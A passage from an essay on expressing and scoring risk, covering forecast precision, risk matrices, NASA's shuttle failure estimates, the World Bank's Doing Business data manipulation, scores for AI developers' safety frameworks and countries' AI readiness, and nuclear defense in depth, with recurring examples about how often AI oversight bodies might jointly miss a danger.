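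The superforecasters' losses from rounding look very large partly because their errors were already so small. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding 2% to the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal categories, about 7%, raises the score to 0.0051. That is almost 13 times as high, although both forecasts were good.

That lowest category runs from 0 to 14%, and the probability that three oversight bodies all miss a problem would usually fall inside it. Across all forecasters, rounding in this category raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly lowered the error on the typical question. Under another scoring rule, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the typical result. Friedman said precision helped especially with very rare events, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum,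 but these figures support that clearly only for the superforecasters.

Every forecaster in the tournament gave a number, and the researchers rounded the numbers afterward. The data therefore can't show whether people think more clearly in words, or how readers react to percentages.

### Reading numbers and producing them

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested both with randomized experiments in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Their main sample was 208 officials at the US National War College, three quarters of them military officers. Another 1,458 people took part online.

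Each participant read three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some participants got percentages and others got phrases. In the middle version of the hostage case, the first group read that analysts thought it 65% probable that the hostages were in a certain compound, and that if they were, special forces had an 80% chance of getting them out alive. The second group read "likely" and "very likely" instead. Participants then rated their support for each proposal on a seven-point scale.

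Percentages lowered online participants' support by 0.45 points, although opponents of percentages had worried that using them would make weak intelligence look scientific and encourage reckless decisions. The War College officials' support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49). Their support changed significantly in only one of nine versions, the middle version of the hostage case, where it fell by 0.92 points. Another 199 officials, at the Air University, read only that version. Compared with phrases, percentages lowered their average support from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised their willingness to wait for more information from 3.14 to 4.11.

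Nothing here suggests that percentages make officials reckless, and the evidence that percentages make them less willing to act comes largely from one scenario.

Arithmetic may explain some of the caution. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are give a 52% chance of success. Someone who reads "likely" and "very likely" can't multiply them and may think the rescue will probably work. The experiment did not test this explanation, and Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution reflects careful thought or a dislike of numbers. Similarly, an assessor who reads that each of three oversight bodies is "unlikely" to miss a danger can't work out from that word how much the second and third bodies add.

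Participants were less accurate when they gave their own estimates as percentages than when they used phrases. The same 208 officials and 1,561 people online answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had 14% more error than those who used phrases, and online participants had 11% more. People who used percentages also gave more extreme answers. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for phrases.

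The size of this penalty depends on which number each phrase is taken to stand for. With two other sets of numbers, it fell to between 6% and 8% for the officials. The penalty came mostly from the worst performers, and it was not statistically significant in the better half of each sample.

The tournament forecasters' percentages contained useful detail, while the officials' percentages made their answers worse. These findings are compatible because removing detail from a number is different from asking someone to give one. The tournament forecasters had also volunteered, answered many questions over months or years, and could revise their answers. An expert who has to supply a beta factor for three oversight bodies is more like the officials, and has no record of earlier attempts to learn from.

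Training helps at least with questions that have known answers. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group, in each of four years. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) reported overconfidence among 1,894 national security officials too, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. It is unknown whether such training would improve estimates of a beta factor, since nobody can tell the expert afterward what the right answer was.

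### What readers think a phrase means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, defines the phrases it uses for probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, what probabilities the panel's sentences conveyed. For both phrases, readers gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their answers closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the phrases apart. The results were much the same in every language.

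An organization can also change its definitions to suit its readers. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) based its lists of defined phrases on evidence about how people already understand them. Readers understood these lists better than the ones the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence were using.

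A better list of probabilities won't clarify phrases like "moderate confidence," which can describe either how probable a claim is or how strong the evidence for it is. A person can be highly confident, for example, that a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads. In 2017 US agencies reported their view that Russia's president had interfered in the previous year's election to help Donald Trump. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" in this, while the National Security Agency had only "moderate confidence." A reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim was less probable or the evidence was weaker. Similarly, "moderate confidence" that an evaluator would catch a danger could mean a 30% chance of a miss, or a 5% chance estimated from only a few tests.

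A numerical range shows that difference, but people who publish estimates sometimes leave it out because they fear losing readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues ran five experiments, published in 2020, to test whether this happens. The experiments had 5,780 participants, and one was conducted with visitors to the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration or global warming, some with a numerical range, some with a statement in words that the figure was uncertain, and some with neither. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

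This is good evidence that officials can publish ordinary statistics with a margin of error. But a range of 0.1% to 10% for the chance that three bodies all miss a danger is far wider than the margins on such statistics. It might well reduce readers' trust in the estimate, and that loss of trust would probably be justified.

### Cox's objection to risk matrices

Many organizations rate risks as low, medium or high, including some AI developers in their reports. A common tool for this is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. In the 2008 article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?", the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

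Take a matrix with only two levels on each side. A probability is high if it exceeds 50%, and a loss is high if it exceeds $50 million. The matrix rates a risk high if both are high, low if neither is, and medium otherwise. Three invented risks then come out as follows:

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | $15 million | Medium | $9 million |
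| B | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| C | 15% | $60 million | Medium | $9 million |

A manager who deals with the medium risks first will leave the largest one until last, which is worse than choosing at random. This happens because the more probable risks in the table do less damage. Cox found that risk matrices can perform especially badly when probability and severity are related in this way. Many real risks follow this pattern, with frequent small failures and rare disasters, and the dangers that oversight bodies miss probably do too.

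A finer grid makes such errors smaller, but each cell still covers unequal risks. Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

A regulator who particularly fears large losses could reasonably use a measure other than expected loss and put C above B. But this doesn't justify putting A above B, because B has a larger expected loss and its loss is more than twice as large as A's. A more serious limitation is that Cox's result is mathematical, so it shows what a matrix can do, not how often people in real organizations make worse decisions because of one. Finding the correct order in the table also required figures, and an assessor whose figures are badly wrong may get the order wrong with or without a matrix.

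### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The form of a question can change a numerical answer far more than rounding does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament on long-term threats to humanity, in which 169 people took part. The institute also asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20.

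It then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin flip, death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance." The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

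| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for 1 in X, after examples | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From any cause | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The examples contained no information about extinction, so most of these people can't have had a firm probability in mind. The test doesn't show which answer was closer to the truth. People may favor whole numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and tiny fractions when shown a list of very rare events. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, it is unclear how much each contributed. Showing the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) would help to separate the two effects.

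Experts who have thought about a question for years would probably shift less than the public. But even a shift a thousand times smaller than the one in the survey would change an estimate by a factor of several hundred. Whether governments should use extinction probabilities at all is a separate dispute, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the skeptical side.

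An assessor who asks experts how often three oversight bodies will all miss a danger can guard against this effect by asking half the experts for a percentage and half for a 1-in-X chance. If the two groups' answers differ by a factor of 100, the assessor should not publish either one as the experts' estimate. The wording of a request for a range also matters. The psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman modestly reduced overconfidence by replacing a request for an 80% range with two separate requests, one for a number that had a 90% chance of being too low and one for a number that had a 90% chance of being too high.

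### Rare failures and slow feedback

Friedman and colleagues rounded tournament forecasts made, on average, 76 days before the question closed. Their conclusions held for the shorter and longer horizons in the data, but no question ran for many years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with extreme risks because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) likewise told critics that the superforecasting program had needed questions with quick answers and had never aimed to estimate the probability of extreme events.

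Even when answers come quickly, the Brier score barely penalizes errors in very small probabilities. Over many events that each have a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% gets an average score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.1% gets 0.00998. The second forecaster understates the risk tenfold but scores less than 1% worse. A regulator who chose forecasters by their Brier scores would have almost no protection against someone who says 1 in 20,000 when the truth is 1 in 2,000.

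By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and specialists did equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models later achieved on three well-known tests, while specialists had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

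If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But faster progress in language models contributed to all of them, so the forecasts were closer to one large error than to four separate ones. The institute also picked these surprises from a longer list. Still, the superforecasters underestimated AI despite their good records on elections and wars, and an estimate of what AI evaluators will miss depends partly on how fast AI improves.

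Some outcomes are hard to score even after they happen. Friedman (2025) says that in national security the line between success and failure is often subjective. The same would be true of many oversight failures. If criminals use a model in an attack a year after its release, the evaluator may say that the danger came from a later update or from tools that didn't exist at the time of the review. Two assessors could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the review missed the danger.

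Planted flaws avoid some of these problems because the people who plant them know what the evaluator should find. Before a test with 50 planted flaws, each assessor could write down how many they expect the evaluator to miss, then learn the result within weeks. After several rounds, the assessors would know whether their estimates tend to be too confident, at least for the kinds of flaws people think to plant.

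## Scores and risk figures under institutional pressure

Planted flaws can correct an assessor who is honestly overconfident. They help less when the assessor's employer wants a particular answer, as NASA did in the 1980s, when it depended on Congress to keep funding the space shuttle.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

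The higher figures came from experience. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's two boosters, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, because early flights expose faults that engineers then fix. He thought NASA might get the rate below 1 in 100 with special care, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

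IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the lowest figure, 1 in 100,000, to safety studies that NASA had to conduct because a shuttle was going to carry a spacecraft with a plutonium power source. In the 1985 study, staff at NASA's Johnson Space Center gave each possible failure a probability level. They assigned level 2 to a fracture in a booster's case or joints, much like the failure that destroyed Challenger. A separate table described level 2 as "remote" and gave that figure as the word's numerical equivalent.

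Two contractors had already studied the same question. The first, J. H. Wiggins, noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between one in 59 launches and one in 34. The committee overseeing the study decided that the shuttle's boosters were more reliable and chose much lower failure rates. The second, Teledyne, reanalyzed the launch records for the Air Force and complained that Wiggins had disregarded the data "apparently per sponsor direction."

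| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range safety officer | 1 in 25 per rocket | Nearly 2,900 past flights |
| Teledyne, 1983 | About 1 in 100 for the boosters | Past flights, reanalyzed |
| Committee overseeing Wiggins, 1979–82 | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per booster | "Engineering judgment" |
| Johnson Space Center, 1985 | 1 in 100,000 for a booster fracture | Table value for "remote" |

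So an estimate close to the engineers' existed three years before the accident, but NASA's own study still used 1 in 100,000. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer gave a target as if it were an estimate, telling a congressional committee that the risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design objective."

By the time Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two was 31%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million. (The record is too short to choose between 1 in 100 and the 1 in 145 that NASA was by then quoting, according to Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*.)

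Engineers also disagreed with each other, and those at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, were much more optimistic than those at NASA. Rocketdyne's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of engine failure, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300 and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to assure the government that the shuttle was safe so that the money would keep coming, or they might have believed the figure, which would mean they were barely communicating with their engineers. A retired NASA director told IEEE Spectrum that some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality" when the program's survival was in doubt. If so, the two explanations are hard to separate.

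NASA also had an honest reason to distrust risk calculations. During the Apollo program, General Electric estimated a less than 5% chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. NASA went on to succeed in six of seven attempts. But according to Apollo's deputy chief engineer, the agency's head had stopped the work before anyone knew the estimate was too low, because he feared the consequences if the number became public.

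### China's place in the Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business report scored and ranked countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company, covering areas such as starting a business, lenders' legal rights and paying taxes. The report had been published for 17 years when, in August 2020, the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) disclosed suspicious changes to the data in two editions. The bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had made the changes and why. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) report the firm's findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

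China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition. Its score then improved, but the scores of similarly ranked countries improved more, so the draft of the next edition put it 85th. Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The bank was also asking its member countries for more capital and expected China to play a key role.

Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled it out for political reasons. Someone then suggested using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average of the two, which would have raised other countries too. A senior director proposed publishing the real numbers with an explanation.

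According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva's adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, instead worked with its managers to find entries to change. They looked for data open to "reasonable question," where a change would do the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One such entry was the score for a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so a higher score was defensible. No other country had the same law, so no other country's score would change. Three such changes raised China's score by nearly a point and returned its rank to 78th.

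No evidence yet shows whether the beta factor for three oversight bodies is 0.1 or 0.5. An analyst under pressure could likewise choose 0.1, which would make a joint miss look almost five times less likely than 0.5 would, without falsifying anything.

Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reported that Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. Djankov told the investigators that he had no role in revising the 2018 edition, but they did not find this credible. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

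In a draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan ranked first and Saudi Arabia second among the countries that had improved most. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. A staff member checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the bank for advice, some of it on subjects the index measured. Most employees the investigators interviewed saw this as a conflict of interest, since a country that bought advice and then rose in the ranking made the advice look effective.

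Pressure could also lower a score. Djankov doubted that Azerbaijan's reforms were real and had the team leave three of them out, although an internal check had confirmed most of the country's data. Azerbaijan's score fell by nearly two points, and the country dropped off the list.

Many employees knew the changes were improper but feared for their jobs. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States. Djankov had also told a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Staff reported the problem to management only after he had left.

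The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business on the day it released the investigation, and said that trust in its research was "vital."

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

A score can also mislead even when nobody has tampered with it. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, assessed how well countries could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and ranked the United States first. COVID-19 began to spread within months, and researchers compared the scores with countries' death rates.

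*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early test covering deaths up to July 2020, found that better-prepared countries tended to report more deaths, the opposite of what was expected, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that most published tests had concluded that the Global Health Security index failed.

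But well-prepared countries may also be better at counting their dead. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 people per million in one country, which records 90% of the deaths, and 1,500 per million in another, which records 40%. The first country reports 900 deaths per million and the second only 600, so the country with fewer deaths looks worse. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed mostly old people.

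*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for both problems. The table shows how death rates 300 days after a country's first case changed with each 10% increase on the index.

| Death rate used | Change | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | +3% | −7% to +14% |
| Corrected for missing data | −7% | −17% to +4% |
| Also adjusted for age | −10% | −19% to 0% |

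The relation was stronger after 100 days, when the fully adjusted death rate was 16% lower. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, also found a change over time in major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Higher scores at first went with more deaths (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (r = −0.55).

Researchers can avoid much of the counting problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not from 2022 to 2024. The relation was weaker among countries at a similar level of economic development, so the index may partly have measured wealth.

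The index was probably more useful than the first studies suggested, but its apparent success depends on which deaths researchers count, when they count them and what they adjust for. A modest average relation across countries is also little help in judging whether the United States deserved first place.

### Percentages for AI companies' safety frameworks

Several groups now score AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion gets 0% if the document never mentions it, 25% if the document addresses it partially, 50% if moderately and 75% if well, with finer steps near the ends of the scale. Firm commitments such as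 "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider."

The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Some criteria count more than others within a group, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the groups, for an average of 34%, the highest overall score. OpenAI scored 33%, the median company 18%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%.

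The order of the leaders depends on the weights. Without the governance group, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42, an Emirati company, would drop from third to fifth. The assessors' choice of what to examine matters even more. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

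Stelling and colleagues state that the percentages measure companies' documents, not their conduct. In their example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without the document that normally contains them. A company can also earn points for setting a danger threshold that is far too high to be useful, or for hiring an auditor who is neither expert nor independent. Scores can become outdated when the documents change, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy behind its 34%.

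A company can raise its score by making firm promises in its framework, but a California law allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that break their own frameworks. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer wording such as "may consider" and accept the lower score.

SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that SaferAI later scored. It disclosed this and published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether G42 got special treatment. The World Bank similarly advised clients that it ranked. Even without favoritism, a company that takes advice from its assessor will probably learn what the assessor rewards.

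### Tiers for 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are for risks from advanced AI. It places each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D at the bottom, on each of 22 indicators, such as incident reporting and emergency response. The tiers depend on 130 yes-or-no questions, which researchers answered from public information available by August 31, 2026.

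A country gets an S on the laws and policies indicator if it has a national strategy, ethical standards and binding AI laws that cover several specified subjects, and if a regulator has penalized or banned a specific AI product or issued a similar decision. A country with the same laws but no regulatory action gets a B.

This comes closer to measuring performance than scoring company frameworks does, because some indicators require evidence that authorities have acted. For example, to reach the top two tiers for control over deployment, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Only five of the 24 countries had done so. But a country would also fail this requirement if none of its systems had needed such action, and it could meet the requirement with a pointless suspension.

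Some of the thresholds are also low. A country can get an A for laws and policies with a bill still before its parliament and one regulatory meeting about an AI product. The assessment describes anything in the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements."

The writing group did not add the tiers into country totals, and it warned readers not to treat the sample as a judgment or ranking of any country's capacity to govern AI. It listed the countries alphabetically within income groups. These choices avoid giving each country a single overall rank, which is what made Doing Business worth fighting over. A journalist could still convert the tiers to points, with five for each S and one for each D, and publish a league table.

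The people behind the assessment also have ties to what it covers. Most of the writing group works at Chinese institutions, China is one of the 24 countries, and the contributors include staff of AI developers such as Alibaba and Baidu. Fixed yes-or-no rules limit how far anyone could favor a country, though choosing the rules still took judgment. Two of SaferAI's assessors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, are also contributors, so agreement between the two AI assessments would be weaker evidence than if they had no people in common.

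### What the scores are good for

The best argument for scoring is that it makes gaps hard to overlook and gives a regulator a clearer place to start than a general statement that "governance needs improvement." Seven of the 12 companies got 0% for involving internal auditors, and almost all got 0% for looking for unidentified kinds of risk. Only six of the 24 countries reached the top two tiers for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

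Comparing companies also weakens the excuse that a safeguard is impractical. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best practice in any existing company framework for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. One company might not be able to adopt all of these practices at once, but a company that rejects one still has to explain why a competitor could promise it.

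Scores can prompt reform too. When Chinese officials complained about their ranking, Kim encouraged them to pass reforms that would raise it. Countries also paid for advice on how to do better, but they did not necessarily improve the right things. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021), a statement by a group that had campaigned against Doing Business, accused the ranking of pushing governments to dismantle labor rights and environmental safeguards. A government can raise its score by sacrificing something the score leaves out.

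### Pressure on judgments without scores

NASA's official policy was to rely on engineering judgment instead of probabilities, but this did not protect its judgments from pressure. Feynman described how NASA loosened its rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have originally approved an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. It then applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for blades at 1,375 seconds, with no margin. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

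Officials used similar reasoning about the boosters' O-rings. Hot gas had eroded one ring by a third of its radius, and a test had shown that a ring would fail only when cut three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a warning. Officials could give a plausible reason at each step without having to change a probability.

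The World Bank's managers had the same freedom because some of its rules were unwritten. Djankov defended leaving out Azerbaijan's reforms by citing the "Uzbekistan Protocol," an unwritten practice that some of his colleagues had never heard of. He also changed the method for scoring investor protection a few weeks before publication, after learning that the change would lower Azerbaijan's score. Employees said the change broke the bank's policy, but none could produce a written rule against it.

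Vague wording makes changes to a safety framework harder to notice. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but outsiders could raise that possibility only because the draft had been specific.

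Altered figures leave evidence, so known scandals may make numbers look more vulnerable than they are. According to the World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020), the bank reviewed the data changes made after its normal checks in five editions of Doing Business and published corrections for four countries. If the report had contained only prose, an editor could have truthfully added that China had made "substantial progress," and no audit would have listed the addition as an irregularity.

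A written assessment would also have given China less to complain about, because its score had improved and only the ranking showed a fall of seven places. Rankings probably attract more pressure than written assessments, but an organization can more easily give in to pressure unnoticed when the assessment is written. We can't tell from these cases which kind of judgment organizations distort more often.

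Machen and colleagues recommended protections that would help with either kind: written procedures, regular audits by people outside the team, and withholding results from the rest of the bank until they were final. NASA already had something similar for the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Feynman saw no sign there of the slipping standards he had found in the engines and boosters. But managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests, arguing that they were no longer needed so late in the shuttle's history.

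## How nuclear regulators combined numbers with defense in depth

Owners of nuclear plants, like the NASA managers who wanted fewer software tests, have asked for relief from safety rules. Since the 1990s they have been able to support these requests with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). When the PRA shows that a safeguard hardly reduces the risk, the regulator has to decide whether the plant must keep it anyway.

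### Structuralists and rationalists

In a 1999 paper, J. N. Sorensen, George Apostolakis, Tom Kress and Dana Powers named two schools of thought on this question. Apostolakis, who had modeled shocks to redundant equipment in 1975, sat with Kress and Powers on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety. The committee attached the paper to *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman.

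Structuralists believe that a plant must have certain layers of defense, whatever the risk calculations show. They ask what would happen if each safety feature failed, and they write the answers into regulations. They also want a balance between preventing accidents, stopping them early and limiting the harm, so a plant that is very good at prevention still needs the other two.

Rationalists start with numerical limits on risk. Analysts use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to show that the plant meets them, then look for what the PRA may have got wrong or left out. Extra layers of defense compensate for these possible errors and gaps, so a plant whose risks are well understood needs fewer.

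The two schools can disagree about a reactor whose estimated risk would be acceptable even without a containment building, the strong shell that holds in radiation if the core melts. Westinghouse's AP1000 has a containment, but its estimated core damage frequency is about one in two million per year. The NRC's usual limit for large early releases of radiation, which could kill people nearby before they can leave, is one in 100,000 per year. Even if every damaged core caused such a release, the AP1000's estimated frequency of such releases would be about one-twentieth of the limit.

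A structuralist would require the containment whatever the risk estimate. The committee acknowledged that a rationalist might conceivably do without it, but a careful rationalist would first ask how far to trust the estimate. Raju counted one core melt per 1,906 reactor-years in the worldwide operating record. A new reactor that did no better and had no containment could exceed the limit by a factor of about fifty, so a rationalist would probably require containment too, for now. A structuralist would still require it after about 300,000 reactor-years without a melt, but a rationalist could then drop it, because that record would support a melt rate below one in 100,000 reactor-years at 95% confidence.

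Sorensen and his co-authors admitted that neither school had a reliable way to tell when a plant has enough defense in depth. Proposals for a numerical test varied. One in the NRC's history of the subject would have limited containment failures to fewer than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. The committee's letter cites a risk study in which a containment that fails in half of such accidents is generally good enough.

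### The committee's complaint

The committee wrote to the chairman because it had seen "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" block changes that risk calculations seemed to justify. It gave four examples:

- Regulators were reluctant to set new leakage limits for steam generator tubes, because the tubes are one of the barriers that hold in radiation.
- They had delayed risk-based criteria for the changes an owner may make to a plant without asking the NRC first.
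- They had been too conservative about "graded" quality assurance, in which the most important equipment gets the strictest checks.
- They had delayed requirements for software-based control systems, for which the NRC has since developed separate criteria.

Each example takes up one sentence of the letter. The committee did not estimate what the delays had cost or how much the changes would have affected safety, so the complaint rests on the members' judgment. They were in a good position to judge, though some of them had spent years promoting PRA.

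A later NRC history, *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), supports this complaint. It found that people had defined the term inconsistently for decades, in whatever way best suited the document they were writing. An official who wants to resist a change can therefore easily find a version of the principle that the change would violate.

Designers who relied on layers of defense had also missed some serious accidents that were later found using PRA. The paper's example is the "interfacing-systems" loss of coolant. High-pressure water from the reactor bursts through the valves that separate it from a low-pressure system, whose pipes run outside the containment. The pipes break, and the reactor loses its coolant outside the containment. The cooling system and the containment appear to be separate layers, but the failure of one set of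 valves can defeat both. The check-valve problem that Rasmussen's team found in the 1970s was of this kind.

PRA had also shown that some rules and equipment contributed little to safety. According to the paper, regulators were less aggressive about removing these than about fixing newly discovered gaps. This is partly reasonable, because a PRA error that leads to an unnecessary repair wastes the owner's money, while one that leads to the removal of a useful rule reduces the public's protection. But useless rules also waste money, and they take inspectors' and operators' time away from things that matter.

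### A limit on the uncertainty as well as the risk

The committee wanted regulators to keep defense in depth, but to show that each measure was necessary and say how much would be sufficient. To define what was sufficient, it proposed that they set limits on both a risk estimate and its uncertainty.

Its example starts with a reactor that has a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year and a containment that fails in half of those accidents. That gives five containment failures per 100,000 years. The limit on large early releases is one in 100,000 per year, so the reactor meets it only if at most a fifth of those failures cause large early releases. If exactly a fifth do, the reactor passes on the usual criteria.

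The committee would add a third test. Suppose the regulator also requires 95% confidence that the true frequency of large early releases is no higher than 2 in 100,000 per year, but the analysts can say with that confidence only that it is no higher than 3 in 100,000 (both figures are invented). The design now fails for lack of defense in depth. One remedy is to improve the containment so that it fails in a third of core damage accidents instead of half. If nothing else changes, the estimated release frequency and its upper bound both drop by a third, and the design just passes.

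Regulators can also accept more uncertainty when the estimate is lower, and the committee suggested this kind of sliding scale. In this example, regulators might allow an upper bound of at most twice the estimate when the estimate is 1 in 100,000, but up to three times the estimate once the better containment has lowered it.

The same test would be useful for the three AI oversight bodies. Suppose a regulator accepts an estimated chance of up to 2% that all three miss a danger, as long as the upper end of the range is no higher than 5%. With a beta factor of 0.1, the estimate is 1.07%, which is low enough. But if nobody can rule out that the bodies all miss the same dangers, the upper end is 10%, and the arrangement fails the test. The developer could respond by giving one evaluator its own source of evidence, or by paying for the joint trials that would narrow the range.

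But analysts can make the uncertainty look smaller by leaving something out. A team that ignores floods will report a narrower range than a team that includes them and admits how little it knows about them. The first team's plant could then pass the committee's test with fewer layers, which is the opposite of what a rationalist wants. The committee knew that a PRA doesn't capture every uncertainty, so it suggested setting the limit on the calculated uncertainty low enough to leave room for the rest. It acknowledged that deciding how low would take considerable judgment.

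### Structure at the top and calculation below

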